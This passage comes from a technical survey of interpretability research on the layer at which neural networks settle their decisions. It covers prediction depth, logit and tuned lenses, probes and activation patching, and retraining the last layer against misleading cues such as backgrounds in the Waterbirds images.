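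Baldock and colleagues introduced the measure in 2021, using nearest-neighbor probes with 30 neighbors and including the raw input as layer 0. They tested two convolutional designs, ResNet18 and VGG16, and a fully connected network with seven hidden layers. For each combination of design and dataset, they trained 250 copies, each on a random 90% of the training images.

Answers for harder inputs settled in later layers. Average depth in ResNet18 was lowest for pictures of clothing, followed by house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Within a dataset, answers for typical members of a category settled early, and some needed no layers at all because the pictures' nearest neighbors in raw pixels already had the right label. Answers for confusing or mislabeled pictures settled near the output. An image's depth was highly consistent across seeds and, to a lesser degree, across designs, so it is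 partly a property of the image. The two convolutional designs agreed with each other more than VGG16 agreed with the fully connected network.

The layer at which an answer settles also predicts which images separately trained copies of a network will disagree on. When the answer for an unfamiliar image settled early, nearly all the copies gave the same label, even if it was wrong. Answers that settled late depended more on the random seed and on which images a copy had trained on.

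In another test, the researchers gave random labels to 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Probes on the earlier layers of VGG16 tended to place these images in their original categories, but probes on the later layers gave the false labels the network had memorized.

A middle layer was also more accurate than the full network on some images outside the training set. On 100 of them, a probe on layer 4 of ResNet18 was right 98% of the time and the full network 25%. But the researchers had chosen images whose predictions settled on the given label in an early layer when the images were in the training set and in a late layer when they weren't. This selection favored images whose neighbors in the early layers had the right label, so the result doesn't mean that stopping at layer 4 would help in general.

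Prediction depth also depends on training. The researchers trained VGG16 to tell horses from deer, using an error measure and a procedure that did little to encourage a wide margin between the two. The categories formed clusters only in the last layers. This network was also less accurate than a normally trained one (69.5% against 87.6%), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of margins.

In language models, the link between difficulty and depth is weaker. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* used the tuned lens on multiple-choice questions in five models and found that right and wrong answers settled at similar layers. Wrong answers settled slightly later in 97% of the comparisons, but 80% of the correlations were below 0.3. The tuned lens could hide part of the difference if it predicts answers before the model has computed them.

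Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation*, found a clearer gap with the raw lens. In three models that describe images, they compared words for objects in the picture with words for objects the model had invented. At each layer, they summed the probabilities of the tokens that ended up as the model's top candidates. Between about layers 20 and 30, the total was higher for the real objects. This total can rise before the top guess changes, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

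### The hard decision layer

Prediction depth assigns a layer to each input. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) argue that each language model also has one fixed layer at which its answers to multiple-choice questions abruptly settle. They tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 four-option questions from each of four datasets.

They applied the logit lens at the final position of the prompt, just before the answer, and ranked the four option letters at every layer. They then averaged the rank of the letter that the model eventually chose. An average near 2.5 is what random ordering would give, and 1 means that the chosen letter was always first. The hard decision layer is the layer with the largest drop in this average:

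$$\ell_{\text{HDL}} = \arg\max_\ell \big[\,\overline{\text{rank}}_{\ell-1} - \overline{\text{rank}}_\ell\,\big]$$

The table gives the results for CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions.

| Model | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy | Rank of chosen letter, before → at the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 25 of 36 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 2.42 → 1.01 |
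| Llama 3.1, 8B | 18 of 32 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 2.54 → 1.52 |
| Mistral, 7B | 20 of 32 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.97 → 1.36 |
| Granite 3.3, 2B | 32 of 40 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 2.45 → 1.73 |

The paper describes the accuracies in one place as averages over all layers before and after the jump, and in another as values at the two neighboring layers. The ranks compare neighboring layers, so they are better evidence of an abrupt change.

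Every model has such a layer by definition, since the average rank has to fall most somewhere. The size of the drop and whether it lasts are more interesting. In Qwen, the top-ranked letter at layer 25 is almost always the final answer. The other three models have only partly settled on an answer after the drop. On three of the datasets, Llama gains another 14 to 17 percentage points of accuracy after the drop in rank, which undermines the paper's suggestion that later layers could be removed without losing performance. Mistral's accuracy is already 0.45 before the drop, well above the 0.25 expected from guessing.

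For a given model, the answer could first be read at the same layer in most cases. The two exceptions were on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, where Llama's layer moved from 18 to 23 and Granite's from 32 to 33. Fine-tuning Llama on similar questions returned its layer to 18, so the claim that fine-tuning leaves the layer unchanged also fails there. These exceptions may be noise, because Llama answered only 32% of these questions correctly and, with 100 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about five percentage points.

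The paper also reports that the jump came earlier in larger models. But there were only four models, each from a different developer, so the pattern could just as well reflect differences in design or training.

### An answer or its letter?

If a multiple-choice question lists A for yellow and B for grey, a model has to arrive at "yellow" and then take the extra step of converting it to "A", which *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) calls symbol binding. The hard decision study tracked only the letters, so the jump may mark where the model converts an answer that an earlier layer already held into a letter.

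Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, separated choosing an option from binding it to a letter in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. They trained linear probes to identify the winning option in school science questions, then reassigned the letters while keeping the options in the same order. Without retraining, the probes' predictions could match either the winning option's position or its new letter, but not both.

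At the line break after the last option, probes on the middle layers could identify the winning option's position in the list but not its letter. Near the point where the model gives its answer, probes on the late layers could identify the letter but not the position. The winning option was therefore readable at an earlier layer, and earlier in the text, than its letter. A lens applied only at the final text position would have missed this earlier signal. However, altering the signal at the line break had almost no effect on the answer, so it may not be what produces the output.

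The results for different label formats in the hard decision study fit this explanation. On the same questions from QASC, a science dataset, Qwen's accuracy after the jump was 0.70 with letters and 0.73 with ordinary numerals, close to the final figures of 0.72 and 0.75. With Roman numerals, it was 0.57 after the jump and 0.77 at the end. The questions and options were the same, so the slower rise with Roman numerals probably comes from producing a less familiar label.

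Translation into a letter may not fully explain the jump. When Qwen wrote out solutions to mathematics problems, its top token also tended to settle around layer 25, although less sharply. Qwen's activations may start to take a form that the output stage can read at that layer, whatever the token. The tuned lens is meant to correct for such a change of format, but *On the Effect of Uncertainty* still found abrupt rises with it in several models, including Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the Llama model here. The jump is therefore unlikely to come only from the raw lens. However, that study also tracked letters, so translation could still have contributed to the rises it found. Wong and colleagues did not test the four models in the hard decision study. Repeating their relabeling test in those models would show how much of the jump comes from translation.

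### The decision and its correctness

A probe trained on right answers and a probe trained on a network's own choices can find different signals in the same layer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared the two in Google's Gemma 4 31B. The model first answered a factual multiple-choice question. In a separate step, it saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know."

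Kumaran recorded the activations just after the first answer, before the model received the second prompt. A linear correctness probe predicted whether the answer was correct, and a linear decision probe predicted whether the model would later keep that answer. Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. The correctness probe reached about 0.66 by layer 30 and stayed there, while the decision probe reached 0.94 at layer 38. At that layer the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.01, so the decision probe was not simply a better detector of right answers.

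The same probes did much worse on activations from the end of the question, before the model had answered. The decision probe reached 0.68 at best and the correctness probe 0.53. Most of the decision signal therefore appeared only after the model had answered. Gemma 3 27B showed a similar separation between the two signals.

Kumaran studied how a model decides whether to keep an answer, not how it chooses one, so layer 38 isn't where Gemma 4 picks an option. The result is still a problem for studies that use a correctness probe to find a decision, as Usama and Chang did. In Gemma 4, a correctness probe would have found a weak signal and missed a much stronger signal of what the model did next.

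### Middle or last layers?

For short answers from language models, "late" should mean the second half of the network, not just its last few layers. The four hard decision layers lie at relative depths of 0.56 to 0.80. Curth and colleagues found something similar in models with 120 million to 14 billion parameters, which read short family stories and had to name how two people were related. In every model, at a layer about two thirds of the way through, the logit lens gave nearly all the probability to family words such as "aunt" or "grandson".

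The right kind of answer becomes readable at that layer, but the correct answer may not be readable yet. In some of the larger models, accuracy on short chains of relationships began to rise several layers before accuracy on long ones. Smaller models showed little difference. Two studies from 2025 that Curth and colleagues discuss found no sign that language models use more depth for harder tasks, but both averaged over all the tokens of longer answers, which could hide the effect.

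The answer was often less clear in the final layers. In almost all the models, the probability of family words dipped there and spread over more tokens. Phi-4-Reasoning was right on up to half of the stories with ten relationships at middle layers but on only 10% at the last layer, where its top token was often a blank to fill in. The researchers suspect that the prompt format was wrong for the model. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the Jacobian lens works best after the first third of a network and before the final layers, which mostly encode the token the model is about to produce.

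Image classifiers have no single typical depth, since the answer settles at the input for some pictures and only at the output for others. Even among language models, the depth varies enough to affect comparisons at matched depths. At a relative depth of 0.7, Qwen, Llama and Mistral have passed their jumps but Granite has not, so Granite's layer could look different from the others even if all four models answer the question in the same way.

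These locations come from small and medium-sized models that had to answer in one token without writing out any reasoning. When a model reasons in text first, it may state its answer there, and the layers that produce the final token may only need to copy it.

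## Does changing the late layers change the decision?

Changing the late layers can change a network's decision. Retraining the last layer alone can change which cue the decision depends on, but only if earlier layers already supply the new cue. Changes to early and middle layers can also alter the decision, so researchers must check exactly what each intervention replaces.

### Information that a network holds but may not use

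A probe can show that a layer contains some information, but not whether the network uses it. In the constructed network B, a probe could read color from the hidden layer, but the color unit had a weight of zero in the readout, so deleting the color information from that layer wouldn't change any of the network's answers.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found something similar in trained networks. They taught small two-layer transformers to continue strings of many kinds of bracket. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent one that is still open. Probes could estimate how many brackets were open at each point, with a correlation of 0.67 in the harder tests. Removing the directions the probes relied on didn't lower the models' accuracy. But when the researchers stopped each closing bracket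 from attending to its matching opening bracket, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 97 percentage points. Blocking a random attention link lowered accuracy by about one point.

Calling the first signal "unused" may still be too strong. In further tests, Sharma and colleagues found that the same information helped steer attention toward the right bracket, so removing it in one place may have left the model other ways to use it.

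Even information in the final layer doesn't always reach the output. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of the trials where the model had given a wrong one. When Usama and Chang removed correctness signals, few answers changed, which also suggests that information can be readable in a model without being used.

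### Activation patching on one pair of inputs

Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. *PatchLens* illustrates it with a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris", and a target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".

1. Run the source prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the target prompt and record the answer, "Rome".
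3. Run the target prompt again, but at one layer and one position in the text, replace the activations with those saved from the source. The later layers then run as usual.

If the answer moves toward "Paris", the replaced activations contain something that distinguishes the two prompts and that affects the output. Researchers repeat the third step for other layers and positions. Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, measure the shift as a fraction:

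$$\text{shift} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{source}} - D_{\text{target}}}$$

In this example, $D$ would be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". If $D$ is −4 for the target, 6 for the source and 1 after the patch, the shift is 0.5, which means the patch moved $D$ halfway from the target's value to the source's.

The choice of prompts limits what a patch can reveal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching between an English and an Italian sentence about the Colosseum finds where the model stores the language, while patching between sentences about the Colosseum and the Louvre finds where it handles the landmark. Neither pair can reveal a component that does the same job for both of its prompts, such as one that makes the answer a place.

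The direction of the patch also matters. Suppose a model needs two components, A and B, to produce an answer. Copying a working A into a run where both are broken won't restore the answer, but copying a broken A into a working run will spoil it. If either component is enough, the results reverse. The first kind of patch tests whether a component is sufficient, and the second whether it is necessary. A patch that has no effect therefore doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the component. Some models also have backup components that make up for part of the loss, about 70% in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite.

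### Counting objects in an image

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared patching with probing in a 12-layer vision transformer that counts black shapes on a grid. The network made no errors on test images containing one to ten shapes. It keeps separate activations for each image patch and for a summary position, the CLS token, which supplies the final answer.

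In the main example, the network answers 2 for an image containing a square and a rectangle, and 1 for an image containing only the square. Copying the rectangle's early-layer activations into the run on the second image changes that answer to 2. This is much like pasting the rectangle into the image, so it gives little evidence about where the network counts.

In the middle layers, copying the *square's* activations from the two-object run into the one-object run also changes the answer to 2, even though both images have the same square in the same place. By that depth, the activations at the square must reflect something about the rest of the image. Yet linear probes recovered the count only poorly from activations at object positions.

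| Position and depth | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching there change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, middle layers | Poorly | Yes |
| Objects, final layers | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS token, middle layers | Yes, about 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS token, final layers | Yes | Yes |

The order in which information moves through the network can explain most of this table. A count held at the object positions near the end comes too late to reach the CLS token. Patching those positions at the last layer can't affect the output, because the classifier ignores them. In the middle layers, the count can be read from the CLS token, but later layers are still adding information from the rest of the image and can correct a patched value.

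The probe may have done poorly on the middle layers partly because it faced a stricter test than the patch. The probe had to name the exact count out of ten, whereas the patch only had to move the answer from 1 to 2. Copying one object's activations from a three-object image into a run with only that object raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. The middle layers may therefore hold a rough signal that more objects are present, enough to change the answer but not to identify the count. These results come from a single trained network and 20 pairs of images.

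### Why late patches succeed

Bhattacharyya and Wein patched Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, on sentences such as "He slept well last night, yet he was ___ to run this morning." The model had to choose "able" or "unable". The right answer here is "unable", but it becomes "able" if "so" replaces "yet". The answer also depends on the first clause, because some sentences begin with something bad, such as breaking rules, and then "so" calls for "unable".

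Patching at the word "so" or "yet" changed the answer only in the early and lower-middle layers. At the last position of the prompt, swapping a layer's full output had little effect in the early layers but flipped the decision around layer 15. This suggests that information about the sentence reaches the last position by about the middle of the network.

The researchers go further. They conclude that the later layers merely pass the decision on, and that swapping activations there can't reverse it. This can be true of a single attention step, which adds only one contribution to the residual stream, but it can't be true of the full state at the last position. To see why, recall that any network splits into an early part $h_\ell$ and a late part $g_\ell$. If we replace the entire representation at layer $\ell$ with the source's, the output is

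$$g_\ell(h_\ell(x_{\text{source}})) = f(x_{\text{source}})$$

A complete swap at any layer always produces the source prompt's answer, even at the input, where swapping is the same as typing in the source prompt.

Patching one position is a weaker intervention, because later layers can still draw on the target's activations at the other positions. But a language model computes its next word from the last position alone, so replacing the full state there after the final layer must give exactly the source's answer. Replacing it just before the final layer leaves little computation that could change that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that a single component copied from layer $N$ of the source run already reflects everything the source's earlier layers did.

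A successful late patch thus shows that the difference between the prompts is present by that layer, but not that the layer computed it. Llama could have combined the connecting word and the start of the sentence at an earlier position and then copied the result to the end.

Such results can easily suggest a late decision, as in *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which studied instructions not to use a certain word. At one position, the researchers replaced activations with those from a prompt without the instruction. In layers 0 to 17, this changed the word's probability by less than 0.01. In cases where the model had obeyed, the same patch raised the probability by 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27, the last layer. The paper concludes that the late layers carry the difference between obeying and disobeying. That is a fair description, but the same rise toward the end would appear if earlier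 layers had computed the instruction's effect at other positions.

### Patches that reveal more

The depth where a patch *starts* to work is more informative than its success at the end of the network. In the bracket models, patching at the closing bracket restored none of the right answers just before the second layer's attention step and all of them just after it. This jump identifies the step that fetches the matching bracket, whereas full recovery after that point was to be expected. Blocking the attention link independently confirmed that the models depend on that link.

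Researchers can also choose prompts so that a successful patch produces an answer that belongs to neither prompt. Suppose the source asks what day is two days after Monday, and the target asks what day is four days after Friday. If a patch transfers only the number, the target's answer should become Sunday, two days after Friday. If it transfers the finished answer, the result should be Wednesday. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) separated the parts of weekday sums in a Llama model in this way. The number of days to add reached the last position at about layer 15, and the answer reached it at about layer 18, which suggests that the model completed the sum between those layers.

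*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) used the same idea with prompts that each contained their own randomized table. A patch that transferred an intermediate result should make the model apply the target's table to the source's value, producing a symbol that appeared nowhere in the source prompt. The researchers could interpret patches this way only at layers 36 to 42. The paper notes that deeper patches replace the late computation "wholesale", so the model outputs the source's finished answer.

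Early layers can have just as much control over the answer. In *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026), researchers took three ten-layer transformers and replaced the signal that one attention route in layer 1 carried from an input to the output positions with the signal from a source run. The answer matched the source run's in about 68% of cases across the three models, though the rate varied widely between them. The decision therefore depends on that route, but because the route carries one of the inputs, the result doesn't show that layer 1 contains the whole rule.

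### A failed patch that was likely to fail

Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, reports that a right answer in the middle layers can have no effect on the output. Zhang asked three models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, whether an object was present in an image. When the models were wrong, the logit lens still ranked the right answer first at some middle layer in 74.5%, 91.0% and 68.5% of cases, respectively.

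Zhang then copied middle-layer activations from questions the models had answered correctly into runs that had ended in errors. This corrected the answer in none of 50 pairs for LLaVA, none of 44 for Qwen, and at most one of 50 for InternVL3 at any one layer and position. Zhang concludes that the right answer in the middle layers is a by-product of the error and doesn't drive the output.

The design makes this conclusion weak. Zhang paired only questions whose right answers differed, because a source with the same right answer might transfer that answer to the output. But since there are only two possible answers, if a model wrongly said "no", the paired question was one where "no" was right and the model had said so. Copying the activations from that question would push the model toward the answer it had already given. So we would expect no corrections even if the middle layers controlled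 the output completely.

It is also unclear whether the middle layers held the right answer. They favored it in 95–100% of the errors where a model answered "no", but in under 5% of those where it answered "yes". The right answer in the first group was always "yes", so the middle layers may have favored "yes" whatever the picture showed. In a further experiment that fits this explanation, adding LLaVA's layer 12 reading to its final scores corrected 122 of 142 errors in a group where the model had answered "no", and none of 51 where it had answered "yes".

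The study therefore doesn't establish a gap between readable and used information. The bracket and counting studies are better evidence for one, because their patches could have changed the answer, and patches at other places in the same networks did change it.

### Birds and their backgrounds

Patching changes activations for one input, while retraining changes the weights and so can alter the rule for every input. If we retrain only the last layer, any change in behavior must come from the readout.

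Researchers often study this with Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which a network must tell land birds from water birds. In about 95% of the 4,795 training pictures, the background matches the bird, with water behind water birds and land behind land birds. A network can therefore do well by relying mostly on the background. Only 240 pictures break the pattern, and the smallest of the four combinations of bird and background has 56.

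Suppose the last hidden layer has one unit for the bird, $b$, and one for the background, $s$. Each is +1 for water and −1 for land. A network that relies too heavily on the background might compute

$$\text{score} = b + 2s$$

and answer "water bird" when the score is positive. A land bird in front of water gets −1 + 2 = 1, so the network gets it wrong. Now we retrain the readout on pictures with equal numbers of all four combinations. The background no longer helps to predict the bird, so its weight should shrink toward zero. With a score of just $b$, the network classifies every combination correctly. The hidden layer hasn't changed, but a different cue now decides the answer.

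If the hidden layer contained only $s$, retraining the readout couldn't help. A land bird and a water bird in front of the same lake would produce identical activations, and any readout would give them the same label.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by training networks normally, then replacing the last layer of each with a new one fitted to a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. The table gives each method's accuracy, in percent, on the group where it did worst. Group DRO, the comparison method, trains the whole network with more weight on the groups it gets wrong.

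| Task | Misleading cue | Normal training | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land or water bird | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| How two sentences relate | Words such as "no" | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

On all four tasks, a new last layer did about as well as retraining everything. Accuracy fell on pictures where the misleading cue had been useful. Average accuracy on the birds, with the groups weighted as in the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

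The networks had evidently learned to recognize the birds even when they relied on the background. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network only on pictures where the background always matched the bird. On normal test pictures, it got 38.4% right in its worst group. It got 94% right, without retraining, when the backgrounds were replaced with plain gray. Part of that skill may have come from ImageNet, which these networks had trained on first.

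### What a new last layer can't supply

A harder test in the same paper used networks that had not been pretrained. Each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and something harder to recognize in its bottom half. During training, the top half always matched the label. The networks learned to ignore the bottom half, and when the two halves conflicted, they got every picture in their worst group wrong. A new readout could still identify the bottom half with high accuracy when it showed other digits or clothes, but not when it showed cars and trucks. The early layers apparently didn't learn the harder cue well enough when the other was perfectly reliable and much simpler.

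Retraining only the last layer also had a limited effect on whether a network classifies by shape or texture. On images where the two conflict, a standard ResNet-50 follows shape 21.4% of the time. Fitting a new last layer to Stylized ImageNet, where textures are misleading, raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. The last layer could give more weight to the shape information it received, but most of the increase required changing the earlier layers.

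Later work has confirmed the main result and narrowed the explanation. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the balance between common and rare groups in the original training data and the data for the new last layer. A new last layer helped markedly only when its data were better balanced than the original data. On the bird and comment tasks, its worst-group accuracy had correlations above 0.9 with that of whole networks trained on data with the same balance. Balanced data therefore helped mainly by changing the readout, as in the two-unit example.

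Hill and colleagues found no strong sign of neural collapse on any of the four tasks, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. They had first suspected that collapse explained the gains, with the common groups dominating the point around which each category's activations cluster. Their finding fits the success of retraining, since a new readout can separate a bird from its background only if the activations still vary with both.

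Results on medical images were less favorable. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that a new last layer could improve performance on the worst group, but the networks remained susceptible to misleading cues. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) got better results by also retraining a step before the last layer, which combines activations from different parts of the image. If that step averages a bird with its surroundings, the last layer may be unable to separate them cleanly. Training the earlier layers to learn a wider range of features improved both methods.

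These results show that late layers select among features that earlier layers supply. That selection can decide the answer when two cues conflict, so the readout is part of the decision rule. But the last layer can't use a cue that the network never learned or has already mixed irrecoverably with other features.

### The best layers to retrain depend on what changed

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, took networks that worked well on one set of images and adapted them to a changed set using a small number of labeled examples. They retrained one block of layers at a time and kept the rest frozen. The best block to retrain depended on the kind of change.

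- When the images were corrupted, for example by noise, retraining the first block worked best.
- When the categories stayed the same but contained different things, such as new kinds of vegetable, a middle block worked best.
- When the link between cues and labels changed, as in the bird and hair-color tasks, the last layer worked best.

In each case, retraining the best block beat retraining the whole network. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the first block's advantage averaged almost three percentage points, though it shrank as the researchers added more examples.

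Two more natural changes gave similar results. In one, a network had to find tumors in tissue images from a new hospital, where lighting and preparation differed. In the other, it had to identify buildings and land use in satellite images from other regions and years. The table shows accuracy in percent for a 12-layer vision transformer.

| Part retrained | Tissue images | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|
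| None | 86.2 | 35.5 |
| Everything | 92.3 | 38.9 |
| Input layer only | 95.6 | 36.0 |
| First three layers | 92.5 | 39.8 |
| Last three layers | 87.5 | 44.9 |
| Last layer only | 90.1 | 36.9 |

A network with two layers makes the logic clear. Lee and colleagues write it as

$$f(x) = v^{\top}\phi(Bx)$$

where $B$ holds the first layer's weights, $\phi$ is a nonlinear step such as ReLU, and $v$ holds the readout weights. Suppose every input now arrives distorted as $Ax$, where $A$ is invertible. Replacing $B$ with $BA^{-1}$ cancels the distortion, and the old readout works again. A new $v$ usually can't do this, because the distortion has already passed through the nonlinear step. Now suppose the inputs stay the same but every answer changes sign. Replacing $v$ with $-v$ is enough, while changing $B$ may not be. If all the readout weights are positive, for example, a ReLU network can't produce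 a negative answer whatever its first layer does.

The researchers also proved that retraining everything can do worse than retraining the first layer when examples are scarce, because the readout shifts to fit the few new examples and loses some of what it learned from the original data. In an experiment without labels, a network kept adapting to a stream of corrupted ImageNet pictures. Adjusting all its weights cut accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while adjusting only the first block raised it to 49.0%.

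The best block to retrain is therefore where the network no longer fits its inputs or labels, which need not be where it makes its decision. Repairing the first block for noisy photographs lets the unchanged later layers work as before, but it doesn't move the rule for recognizing a dog into the first block. The success of last-layer retraining on the bird task likewise shows that the network weighted the cues badly, not that the last layer normally makes the whole decision.

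Work on robots has extended this pattern to much larger systems. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) studied five models, with 93 million to 7 billion parameters, that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They retrained one part of a model at a time and measured how much its weights changed. The image part needed the largest adjustments when the appearance of a scene changed, and the language part needed them when instructions were reworded. New objects affected both the image part and the part that produces movements. These results held in all five models and on two sets of tasks. However, the size of a weight change is only a rough guide to where a fault lies, because a large part can compensate for faults in other parts.

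When several things changed at once, retraining a single part of the model was not enough. Syed and colleagues kept the number of trainable weights fixed and varied where they placed them in the 7-billion-parameter model. The model completed 56.1% of its tasks when they retrained only the part that seemed to need it most, 62.4% when they spread the weights evenly, and 73.4% when they divided them according to each part's estimated need.
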